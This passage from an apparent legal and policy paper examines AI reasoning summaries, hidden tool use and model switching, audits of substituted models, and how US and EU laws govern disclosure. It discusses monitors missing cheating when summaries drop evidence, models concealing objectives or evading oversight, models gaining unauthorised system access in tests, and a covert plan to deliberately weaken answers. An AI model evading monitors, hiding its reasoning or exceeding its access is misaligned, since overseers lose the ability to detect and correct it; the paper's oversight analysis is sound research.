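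Other complaints suggest that the problem extends beyond one model or company. JD42 reported in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* that one of OpenAI's summary settings had stopped producing text. In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a programmer describes requests to Gemini 3 Pro that suddenly stopped returning summaries, although the model still supplied them when it streamed its output. These individual reports cannot show how common the gaps are.

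Developers differ in how clearly they warn customers that a summary may be missing. Google's *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese edition of its guide that covers newer models, lists several cases in which this can happen, such as simple requests that involve little reasoning, and tells programmers always to allow for an empty summary. OpenAI wrote in its pre-Astra guide that its sample request "will return" a summary along with the answer. Vercel, whose software connects programmers to several developers' models, warns that asking for a summary does not "guarantee summary text".

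An empty summary is also ambiguous, because Astra sometimes writes almost nothing in its chain of thought. Customers can often resolve the ambiguity by checking the number of hidden reasoning tokens in their usage records. If a request used 5,000 reasoning tokens and returned no summary, the summary is missing, but if it used none, there was nothing to summarise. Customers can therefore measure fairly well how often summaries are missing, but the token count doesn't show whether the summaries they receive are accurate.

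### How accurate the summaries are

Checking a summary requires comparing it with the original reasoning, which only the developer and a few evaluators with special access can do for most leading models. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* said in June 2025 that no tool existed for assessing how faithful summaries were to the full text.

Anthropic tells customers that summarisation "preserves the key ideas" of Claude's thinking, but gives no figure to support this. As with the company's stated opinion in *Omnicare*, the claim could mislead customers if Anthropic had never tested it.

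A developer could use methods it already has to measure how much its summaries weaken monitoring. OpenAI, for example, could repeat its monitorability evaluations with the monitor reading summaries instead of the raw reasoning, then count how many more cases of cheating the monitor missed. This count would be more useful than a measure of how similar the two texts are, since a summary can match 99% of the original and still omit the sentence about cheating.

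Outside researchers could run a similar experiment on an open-weight model with their own summariser. They would learn how easily summaries in general lose evidence, but not how well OpenAI's or Anthropic's summariser preserves it.

### Three labels for the same text

Anthropic returns its summary in a field named "thinking", and a sample program in its documentation prints "Thinking" before it. Google's sample programs print "Thought summary" in one place and "Thinking..." in another. Programmers often copy such examples, so these words may well appear on users' screens.

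The wording of the summaries makes confusion more likely. OpenAI gives an example in which a programmer asks for the capital of France and the summary begins "I'm looking at a straightforward question". A user who reads that under the heading "The model's thinking" will naturally take it for the model's own working. Even if the label is loosely true because the text is about the model's thinking, it leaves out that the words are a condensed version, which in Claude's case a different model wrote. The label is much less likely to mislead programmers who have read the documentation, because they already know this.

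The label "a summary of the model's thinking" is accurate, and readers expect a summary to omit detail but keep the main points. The label could become a half-truth if the developer knew that its summariser removed every mention of rule-breaking or regularly turned uncertain conclusions into confident ones. The developer could give the summariser's error rate in the documentation, since a label has no room for it.

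Without a label, the result depends on what else is on the screen. If an app shows only the answer, the developer has said nothing about the model's reasoning, which would be a pure omission under *Macquarie*. But users have some reason to think the model is speaking if the app shows "I'm looking at a straightforward question" just before the answer. A court might treat displaying that text as a statement about where it came from, though this is open to argument.

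A rule against misleading labels could encourage companies to remove labels, leaving users with less information. To prevent this, legislators would have to require a label whenever an app displays a summary. This duty would fall most naturally on whoever designs the screen, often the deployer. The developer would still have to tell the deployer whether the text is a summary.

### An audit based on summaries

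In a hypothetical example, a deployer's agent produces 10,000 blocks of reasoning a month, and the deployer's auditor checks the agent's conduct by reading the summaries. Short jobs produce 9,000 of the blocks, all with summaries. Long jobs produce the other 1,000, and 80% of those have no summary. The auditor therefore has summaries for 9,200 blocks, or 92% of the total. The 80% is AISI's worst case, and the other figures are invented.

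Coverage that looks good overall can still miss most of the evidence of misconduct. Suppose that 60 blocks contain such evidence and 50 of them come from long jobs, where the agent has more opportunities to go wrong. The auditor receives summaries for all 10 blocks from short jobs but, if the missing summaries are spread evenly, for only 10 of the 50 from long jobs. If the summariser keeps the incriminating evidence three times out of four, the auditor can find only 15 of the 60 cases. The auditor could have found 45 if every summary had arrived, and all 60 in the raw text.

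This deployer already knows from the documentation that it is reading summaries. The material facts are how often summaries are missing on long jobs and how often they omit evidence of misconduct. A deployer that learned it could find at most a quarter of the cases would probably start checking the agent's actions directly, or limit what the agent could do without approval. If the developer advertised the overall figure of 92% while knowing about the gaps in long jobs, it would be telling a half-truth.

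How the developer makes the summaries matters less if it publishes their error rate. If it doesn't, learning that a filter removes certain passages would at least warn the deployer to expect losses, though it wouldn't show how large they are. A change of method matters more. If a new summariser kept the evidence only half the time, the auditor would see 10 cases instead of 15, and the agent would appear to have improved by a third without behaving any better.

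Regulators need the same figures if they rely on deployers' audits or, as AISI intended, on summaries of their own tests. They should ask for results on long agent tasks specifically, since an average dominated by short questions would hide the gaps. Officials may also need to know that the reasoning is summarised, since they could easily have learned about Claude from a survey as mistaken as Ansari's.

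Ordinary users mainly need to know that they are reading a summary. The patient asking about two medicines may treat a confident line of "thinking" as a sign that the model had no doubts, and decide not to call the pharmacist. Knowing that the line is a summary gives the patient a reason to check. An error rate would be much less useful, because a patient who learned that 95% of summaries were accurate still could not tell whether this one was.

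## Tool use and model switching that users cannot see

A user who could read a model's whole chain of thought might still not know how it produced its answer. The model may have searched the web, run code, passed part of the job to other models or followed instructions that neither the user nor the deployer wrote. A different model may have written the answer, and a reasoning summary may omit all of this.

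### What each interface reveals

A deployer has to switch on web search in OpenAI's API, but the model then decides when to use it. OpenAI returns a record of each search, which "usually (but not always)" includes the words the model searched for. The answer links to the most relevant pages. The full list of pages the model consulted is often longer, and OpenAI supplies it only on request. OpenAI also supplies the output of code run on its servers only on request.

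Developers reveal much less about subagents, which are extra copies of a model, or other models, that do parts of a job. OpenAI lets three of them work at once by default and sets no fixed limit on the total. The deployer can see when a subagent starts and when it calls a tool that the deployer runs. But OpenAI encrypts the messages agents use to assign tasks and report back. When subagents are in use, it also doesn't support reasoning summaries or a cap on tool calls, so deployers have fewer ways to follow or limit the work even though there is more of it.

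SpaceXSI, which develops Grok, reveals even less. Its *Multi Agent* describes teams of 4 or 16 agents. Customers pay for every agent's tokens and tool calls but see only the leader's tool calls and final answer. SpaceXSI says this keeps responses "clean and focused", which is a reason to leave out the other agents' work by default. Customers can request a copy of that work, but it is encrypted, and SpaceXSI doesn't explain why.

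Developers can also add instructions to a request. When a deployer turns on subagents, OpenAI appends a message telling the models how to work as a team, and the deployer cannot edit or remove it. OpenAI publishes the text in its guide, so a deployer puzzled by its agents' behaviour can at least check what instructions they received.

Routing a request to another model can change an answer more than any of these steps. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. If one flags a request that a deployer sends to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic refuses it unless the deployer has opted to have another model answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when another model answers, the response names it, marks the handoff and lists each attempt. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send requests in the same conversation straight to the replacement.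 Those responses name the replacement but don't mark the handoff, so software that looks only for the marker will miss the switch.

Switching is on by default in Anthropic's own apps. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and that they can turn switching off. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger a switch without typing anything sensitive. Some requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 now also fall back to weaker models.

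### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic was less open about this when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It announced that Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, would answer requests that its classifiers linked to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. It promised that "users will be informed whenever this occurs" and said the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

The announcement left out a fourth safeguard, which covered requests for help in building the most advanced AI models. Anthropic described it in the 319-page system card, which originally said that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic later replaced that wording, but the programmer Willison (2026) had already copied it to his blog. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective, for example by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal numbers.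 An engineer might abandon a good idea because of deliberately poor advice.

Researchers and policy experts objected within hours, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Its statement, which Willison quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), explained why it had hidden the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it takes longer to make robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and interfere with fewer harmless requests. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms with the visible safeguard. But under *Basic*, even a good reason for secrecy would not have made the hidden safeguard immaterial.

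Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Averages like this can mislead, as the SEC's staff warned that small accounting errors can. If engineers building advanced models sent 0.1% of all requests and received every weakened answer, the safeguard would weaken 30% of the answers they received.

The announcement resembled the land seller's half-truth in *Macquarie*. Anthropic listed three areas, promised to tell users about switches in them, and omitted the one area where it would tell them nothing. It could reply that the announcement referred readers to the system card, which contained the rest. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that it hid the policy, but even a researcher who had read the card could not tell which answers Anthropic had weakened. A rule that only required Anthropic to name the model that answered would not have helped,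 because that model was Fable 5.

The promise to inform users also depended on other companies. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide Anthropic published on launch day, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) told programmers that some switches would be "invisible" while an answer was streaming. The programmers' software had to check the usage record to detect them. Anthropic now marks these switches at the start of the response, but a deployer can still choose not to tell its users.

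Customers can only complain about switches they notice, and their reactions to the visible ones are some evidence that switching is material. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models. He said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the switches. By then Anthropic was promising 85% fewer of them on medical and biology questions.

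### Checking from outside

Anthropic now tells customers when it switches models, but a dishonest provider would not. Some businesses have passed off human labour as AI, which has led to prosecutions. The risk of undisclosed switching is greatest when a company sells access to a model that someone else developed, since it can save money by using a cheaper one. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a good audit should rarely accuse an honest provider, rarely miss a dishonest one, and keep working when the provider tries to evade it.

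Detecting a substituted model is difficult because honest providers run the same model with different software and settings, so their answers vary. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual responses that would be unusual for the advertised model at any temperature, the setting that controls how much the model's word choice varies. The researchers collected 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest services. Their test wrongly flagged each of these services at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider substituted another model for 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings.

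Those rates would still produce many false accusations if cheating were rare. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 providers, 50 of which are cheating in this way. With a 69% detection rate, the auditor would catch about 35 cheating providers, but with a 6.9% false-alarm rate, it would also accuse about 66 of the 950 honest providers. Only about a third of the accusations would be correct, so a regulator should treat a positive result as a reason to investigate further.

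The researchers tested services that claimed to run Qwen or Gemma models. Anyone can download these models and calculate how likely they are to produce a given response. Outsiders cannot do this for Claude or GPT-6 Astra because their developers keep the weights private. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to identify such models from their reasoning summaries alone. This approach uses what customers receive, but it cannot work on requests that return no summary. Ansari lists lying about a model's identity among the ways a deployer could defeat oversight, and finds no mechanism adequate against a deployer with the resources of a powerful state.

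Customers also have trouble checking what they pay for. SpaceXSI reports the number of reasoning tokens but encrypts the reasoning itself. In a sample record in Cloudflare's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent*, 2,704 of 3,159 output tokens, or 86%, were reasoning. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a provider could exploit this through token inflation (overstating or padding the reasoning) or call inflation (padding the number of hidden calls to tools and models).

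Researchers have tried to catch token inflation with and without the provider's help. In *CoIn* (2025), a trusted third party checks the reported token count against fingerprints of the hidden tokens, then tests whether the hidden text is relevant to the task. The method detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) estimates the count from the prompt and answer, which a customer can do alone.

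*Token Inflation* (2026) found that a dishonest provider could defeat both methods, and could inflate counts by an average of 1,469% without CoIn detecting it. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, that would raise the charge for 1,000 tokens from 5 cents to 78 cents. The experiment is not evidence that any provider has done this. But deployers can use the token count to tell a missing summary from an absence of reasoning, and the finding means they have to take that count on trust too.

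### What a benchmark score leaves out

Tools can also make a model look more capable than it is. Anthropic reported that earlier Claude models struggled with the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even with extra software to help them, while Fable 5 finished it using only screenshots. Someone who knew only how far each model got would underestimate the difference in their abilities.

The same problem arises with more serious tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, under "agentic search" and includes a blocklist for it. Without a blocklist, a model that can search the web might find the answers.

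Suppose model A scores 50% on a test without search and 70% with it, while model B scores 60% and 75%. If A's developer advertises its 70% beside B's 60% and doesn't mention search, both figures are true but buyers will choose the weaker model. Readers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because tools help some models more than others. When Anthropic gave its models a file for taking notes in the card game *Slay the Spire*, Fable 5's performance improved three times as much as Opus 4.8's.

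Model switching can distort scores too. The UK AISI's testing software lets evaluators name a second model to answer any question that Fable 5's classifiers block. If Fable 5 answered 800 of 1,000 questions and got 80% right, and Opus 4.8 answered the other 200 and got 40% right, the combined score would be 72%. A safety researcher would be wrong to treat that as a measure of Fable 5's ability, but it might be more useful than the 80% figure to a customer whose own blocked requests would also go to Opus 4.8. Evaluators reporting honestly would disclose which tools the model had and whether another model answered any of the questions.

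### A law firm, a hospital and a restaurant bill

The following cases apply the materiality test to these hidden steps. The figures in them are invented.

A law firm uses a research assistant that a software company built on a leading model. A lawyer asks whether regulators would object if one named company bought another. The takeover is secret, but the model searches the web for both names. In one mode of Microsoft's web search service, the model forwards the user's query directly to the search tool.

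If the firm's lawyers ask 100,000 questions a year, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a leak that costs $5 million, the expected loss is $500,000 a year. The firm would want web search turned off if doing without it would cost $50,000 in lawyers' time. The possibility of an outside search is therefore material, so the firm needs to know about it before anyone types a question. The software company already knows that such searches are possible, because it had to enable the search tool.

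A hospital tests a model on past cases before pharmacists use it to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs. The pharmacists see 10,000 such combinations a year, and the model misses 1% of them, or 100. Without telling anyone, the hospital's supplier then turns on fallback, which sends a tenth of the cases to another model that misses 4%. The two models now miss 90 + 40 = 130 combinations a year.

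The overall miss rate has risen by only 0.3 percentage points, but 30 more patients a year are at risk, and the hospital would surely have wanted to know. Anthropic allows the supplier to name a replacement model, so the hospital could have asked for one it had also tested. Testing the current default replacement would not be enough, because Anthropic can change it. For example, flagged biology requests to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8 at launch but now go to Opus 5. Even a switch to a better model could be material, since the hospital would have no evidence that it was better at checking prescriptions.

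In the third case, a group of friends asks a chatbot to split a restaurant bill of £86.40 six ways. The model runs a short program on the developer's servers and answers £14.40. The friends would do nothing differently if they knew about the program, except perhaps trust the answer more. But knowing about the program would matter to a researcher testing how well the model does arithmetic unaided.

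### Facts that always matter and facts that sometimes do

Anyone who chooses a model by name needs to know whether the provider may replace it or deliberately weaken it, because that could change their choice. People also need to know whether their words may go to an outside service, so they can decide what to type. These facts are worth stating for every product, even though some users will ignore them. The importance of most other steps depends on how the product is used.

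| Fact | Law firm | Hospital | Friends with a bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider may replace or weaken the model | Material | Material | Material if they chose the model |
| Questions may go to an outside service | Material | Material | Material before they type anything private |
| Which model answered this request | Sometimes material | Material | Immaterial |
| What the model searched for | Material if it could identify a client | Material if it could identify a patient | Immaterial |
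| How many subagents worked on the answer | Usually immaterial | Material if its tests used a different number | Immaterial |

Developers could object that listing every internal call would bury the facts that matter. If 16 agents each made 20 tool calls, a single question would produce 320 entries, the kind of overload the Supreme Court feared in *TSC*. This is a good reason to keep the full list off the user's screen, but it doesn't justify withholding a log from deployers that want one. OpenAI already handles web pages this way, citing a few in the answer and supplying the full list on request.

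Customers would also rarely see a notice that appears only when something departs from what they were told. By Anthropic's launch figures, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions would have needed no notice of a switch. The harder problem is that developers would have to decide which steps were routine enough to leave out. Anthropic could easily have classified its hidden safeguard as routine because it affected only about one request in 3,300, yet the safeguard caused an outcry within hours.

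## What existing law already requires

None of the main laws in the United States or the European Union explicitly requires a developer to disclose whether its model's reasoning stays in natural language. Existing laws do compel some other disclosures. European officials, for example, can demand a description of a model's architecture, which would come close to telling them whether it reasons in language. Older laws on advertising and fraud also punish some misleading statements that developers make about their models. Other disclosures are voluntary, such as OpenAI's figures on Astra's monitorability and Anthropic's notices to customers when it switches models.

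### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The act covers "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and places extra duties on large ones, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

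When a frontier developer releases a new model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report containing seven items, none of which shows whether the model reasons in natural language. Five are routine, such as a release date and a way to contact the company. The other two are the languages the model supports and its "modalities of output". A developer could truthfully report the same two items for a model that reasons entirely in internal numbers and then answers in English as for one that reasons in English throughout.

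Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. These summaries might reveal that a model is hard to monitor. But the act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. If a hospital's supplier quietly switched models and pharmacists missed 30 more dangerous prescriptions a year as a result, the harm would still fall far below the threshold.

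Safety frameworks may require more disclosure. Each large developer has to publish and follow a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. Suppose a framework promises that monitors will read the raw chain of thought of every model the company uses internally. If the company adopted a model that reasoned without text, it would have to either break the promise, which is a violation, or publish a revised framework within 30 days and justify the change. The public would then learn about the switch soon after it happened. A company could avoid this by promising only "a range of monitoring techniques". Its framework also sets out how it decides whether a modified model needs a new transparency report, so it could choose criteria under which extra loops do not count.

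The act gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer that cannot read its model's reasoning is less likely to notice and report such an incident.

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. This ban is the part of the act most like securities law. It is not limited to particular documents, so it should cover interviews and social media posts. The act does not define "materially".

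A claim such as "our monitors read the model's reasoning for signs of sabotage" is about managing catastrophic risk. It would probably be misleading if the monitors saw only summaries and a large share of those were missing. The ban probably also covers OpenAI's commitment in Astra's system card not to let monitoring degrade beyond a limit. That commitment could be misleading if OpenAI had no limit in mind. But a false claim on a product page that users can follow every step of a model's thinking would usually fall outside the ban, because few readers would take it as a statement about catastrophic risk. The same goes for most claims about tools and subagents.

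SB 53 exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An employee who copied last year's description of the company's monitoring without checking it might have acted in good faith but not reasonably. Unlike Rule 10b-5, SB 53 can therefore apply to careless statements.

In a comment on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a reader objects that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. This is a real problem for voluntary remarks, such as Pachocki's post comparing Astra's depth with GPT-4's. It matters less for the reports that developers must publish, since leaving out a required item is itself a violation. Unfortunately, reasoning modality is not a required item, so developers are safest saying nothing about it.

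Only California's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while the bill was under discussion, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. They also added the good-faith exception. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied would break the act without risking this fine. The fine is trivial for the largest developers. Anthropic had revenue of $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). The act does not explain how to count violations, so a company that repeated a false sentence in ten documents might face one fine or ten.

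Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They generally have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer that included its model's design in a report could therefore redact it, but readers would know that something was missing.

### New York's RAISE Act

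New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment brought the act closer to SB 53, partly by defining large developers by revenue instead of computing power.

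New York will require a transparency report with the same seven items as California's, judging by the list in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Like California's, the report therefore covers output modality but not reasoning modality. New York also borrows California's exclusions from catastrophic risk. Davis Polk's list of these exclusions includes harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

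An amendment may have weakened the act's ban on misleading omissions. An article in the National Law Review describes the original act as banning knowingly false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in the documents it required. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the amended ban as one on false or misleading statements. Under the original wording, the attorney general could have argued that a safety document misled readers by leaving out a major change in how the model reasoned. That argument is harder to make under the amended wording, although the attorney general could still challenge a half-truth.

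New York is stricter than California in other ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will evaluate large developers. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. As in California, customers misled by a developer cannot sue under the act.

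### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that requires developers to describe how a model is built. Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which include all the leading language models. They must keep technical documentation and hand it over when the AI Office, part of the European Commission, or a national authority asks for it. (Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a "systemic risk".)

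Annex XI to the act sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. They include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the modality and format of its inputs and outputs, and its design specifications, including the key design choices and the reasons for them. A developer that fed a model's internal states forward, or ran some layers four times, could hardly describe its key design choices honestly without saying so.

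The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. For these models, the documentation must also cover test results and, where applicable, a detailed description of how the system's software components feed into one another. This could include the model that writes reasoning summaries, the classifiers that divert requests and the tools the developer runs. But a developer might argue that the description isn't "applicable" to these parts because they belong to its product and not to the model.

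Annex XII governs what developers give to businesses that build the model into their own AI systems. These businesses are entitled to a description of the architecture and of how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, but not to the design choices or the reasons for them. Article 53 adds that the documentation should give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A business could argue that a steep fall in monitorability is a limitation. A company that only gives its staff accounts on the developer's chatbot is not entitled to this documentation. Neither are ordinary users, although Article 50 entitles them to know that they are dealing with an AI system.

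Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Developers use the Code's documentation form to give a general description of a model's architecture, for which the form offers "a transformer architecture" as an example. A developer could truthfully give that answer for either an ordinary model or a looped one.

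The safety chapter is more useful. Its signatories give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, including a high-level description of its architecture and how it differs from the company's earlier models. A regulator comparing Astra with Sol would need this comparison, although a high-level description might not include a figure for depth. Signatories publish a summary of these reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code also lists transparency into chains of thought, but only as one example of an emerging safety measure that companies might use.

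These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026, a month before Astra's release. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, or that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The second ground applies only if the AI Office asks for information, but a developer that then left the loops out of its answer could be liable even if every sentence in it was true.

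### What developers tell consumers

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in most kinds of business. Under a 1983 policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

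The FTC's test for deception suits reasoning summaries well. Suppose a health app shows a patient a summary written by a second model under the heading "The model's thinking". The FTC would look at the impression the whole screen leaves on an ordinary user. An accurate explanation in the documentation for programmers would be little defence, since the patient will never read it. The FTC would still have to show that the difference between the summary and the original reasoning was material. It presumes materiality for express claims, but for an implied claim it might need evidence that patients who mistook the summary for the original reasoning were less likely to check the answer.

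Companies also need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. In 2024 the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service, which it called "the world's first robot lawyer", performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text. A developer that advertised its summaries as faithful without comparing them with the original reasoning would be taking a similar risk.

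The FTC has more difficulty acting against a company that stays silent. International Harvester made tractors that could spray burning fuel at the driver if someone removed the fuel cap, and it knew of the danger for years before it gave adequate warning. In 1984 the FTC concluded that this pure omission was not deceptive, partly because consumers hold countless mistaken beliefs that sellers did nothing to create, but it ruled that the failure to warn was unfair. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

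Failing to tell chatbot users about a model's loops would rarely injure them in this way. Anthropic's original plan to weaken some of Fable 5's answers might have come closer to causing such an injury, because customers who paid for good advice could not have avoided a loss they couldn't detect. Anthropic could have replied that the plan protected the public.

The FTC's penalties are also weak for a first offence. It can usually seek fines only after it has obtained an order against a company and the company has broken that order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court removed the agency's main way to win refunds for customers. Many states have their own consumer protection laws, some of which let individuals sue.

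### False claims about AI to investors

The law has protected investors better than customers, at least against crude lies. In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had falsely said that it used AI to analyse its clients' spending and social media data and invest accordingly. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not support the claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. The SEC relied on rules that investment advisers can break through carelessness alone.

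The Presto case, which the SEC settled in January 2025, is closer to hidden tool use. Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. For a time, it did not tell investors that all its deployed units ran on another company's technology. After introducing its own version, it said the system eliminated human order-taking, although workers had to step in on the great majority of orders. The SEC did not fine Presto, partly because of its poor finances. If those workers had been a second AI model, the case would look much like a company selling one model under another's name.

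Concealing human labour can also lead to criminal charges. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that the app used AI to complete purchases. Prosecutors alleged that its automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines were filling in the purchase forms.

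Investors have also sued companies over their statements about AI. In January 2025 a federal judge in New York allowed a suit to proceed against GigaCloud, an online marketplace for bulky goods, over statements in its offering documents that it used AI in its logistics. That June, investors sued Apple, alleging that it had promoted new AI features for its assistant Siri without having a working version.

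These cases were about whether a product used AI at all or worked as promised, not whether a working model reasoned in text. The principle should carry over, because a claim about how a model reasons can be as specific as a claim about who takes a drive-through order. Such a claim would be much harder to prove false, though, because an investigator can count the workers in a call centre, but only the developer can see most of what happens between a model's tokens.

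### Anthropic's prospectus

The risk factors in a prospectus can reveal things that a developer might leave out of a system card. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft. It published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, so officials had the document for almost five months before the public saw it.

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's S-1 filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). SpaceX's risk factors took up 38 pages. Anthropic warns investors that its models are becoming harder to monitor as they get better at circumventing oversight, and that agents may work too fast for human reviewers to follow (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It also says that the models can conceal their objectives or behaviour, and that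 its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

These warnings are useful, but they describe an effect without its cause. Investors cannot tell from them whether Claude's chains of thought have become less informative, whether Claude is reasoning more without text, or whether it has become better at recognising tests. They also cannot tell whether Anthropic plans to change the design.

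The word "may" could cause legal trouble, because a warning that something could happen can mislead if it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had described security and privacy problems as risks without disclosing that it had already found a serious one. Whether "may decline" was misleading therefore depends on what Anthropic had found in its tests by October.

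The prospectus also contains a reassurance that depends on monitoring. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reported that the company said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing their own goals or trying to evade oversight. As with the opinion in *Omnicare*, readers will assume that the company investigated properly. The reassurance is much more credible if the investigators could read reasoning that reflected what the models were doing.

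Anthropic warned in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatic AI-driven acceleration, according to Rijo. On 10 November it said that it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models. Investors received these two updates on a single safety threshold in just over two weeks. Section 11's near-strict liability gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep investors informed, but the company has no comparable reason to correct an old system card.

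The cover of Anthropic's prospectus states that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document, and that it is a crime to suggest otherwise. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company still understated the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary ones.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and he proposes a second prospectus written for the public. The objection is a good one, and more pages of risk factors would not answer it. A change in reasoning modality belongs in a prospectus if it threatens Anthropic's business. If the change only made the model riskier for a hospital, Anthropic might not have to mention it. Even if Anthropic did mention it,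 the hospital would struggle to find it, since 69,800 words take more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. A developer that never sells securities to the public does not have to file a prospectus.

### Bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the publication Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

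Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

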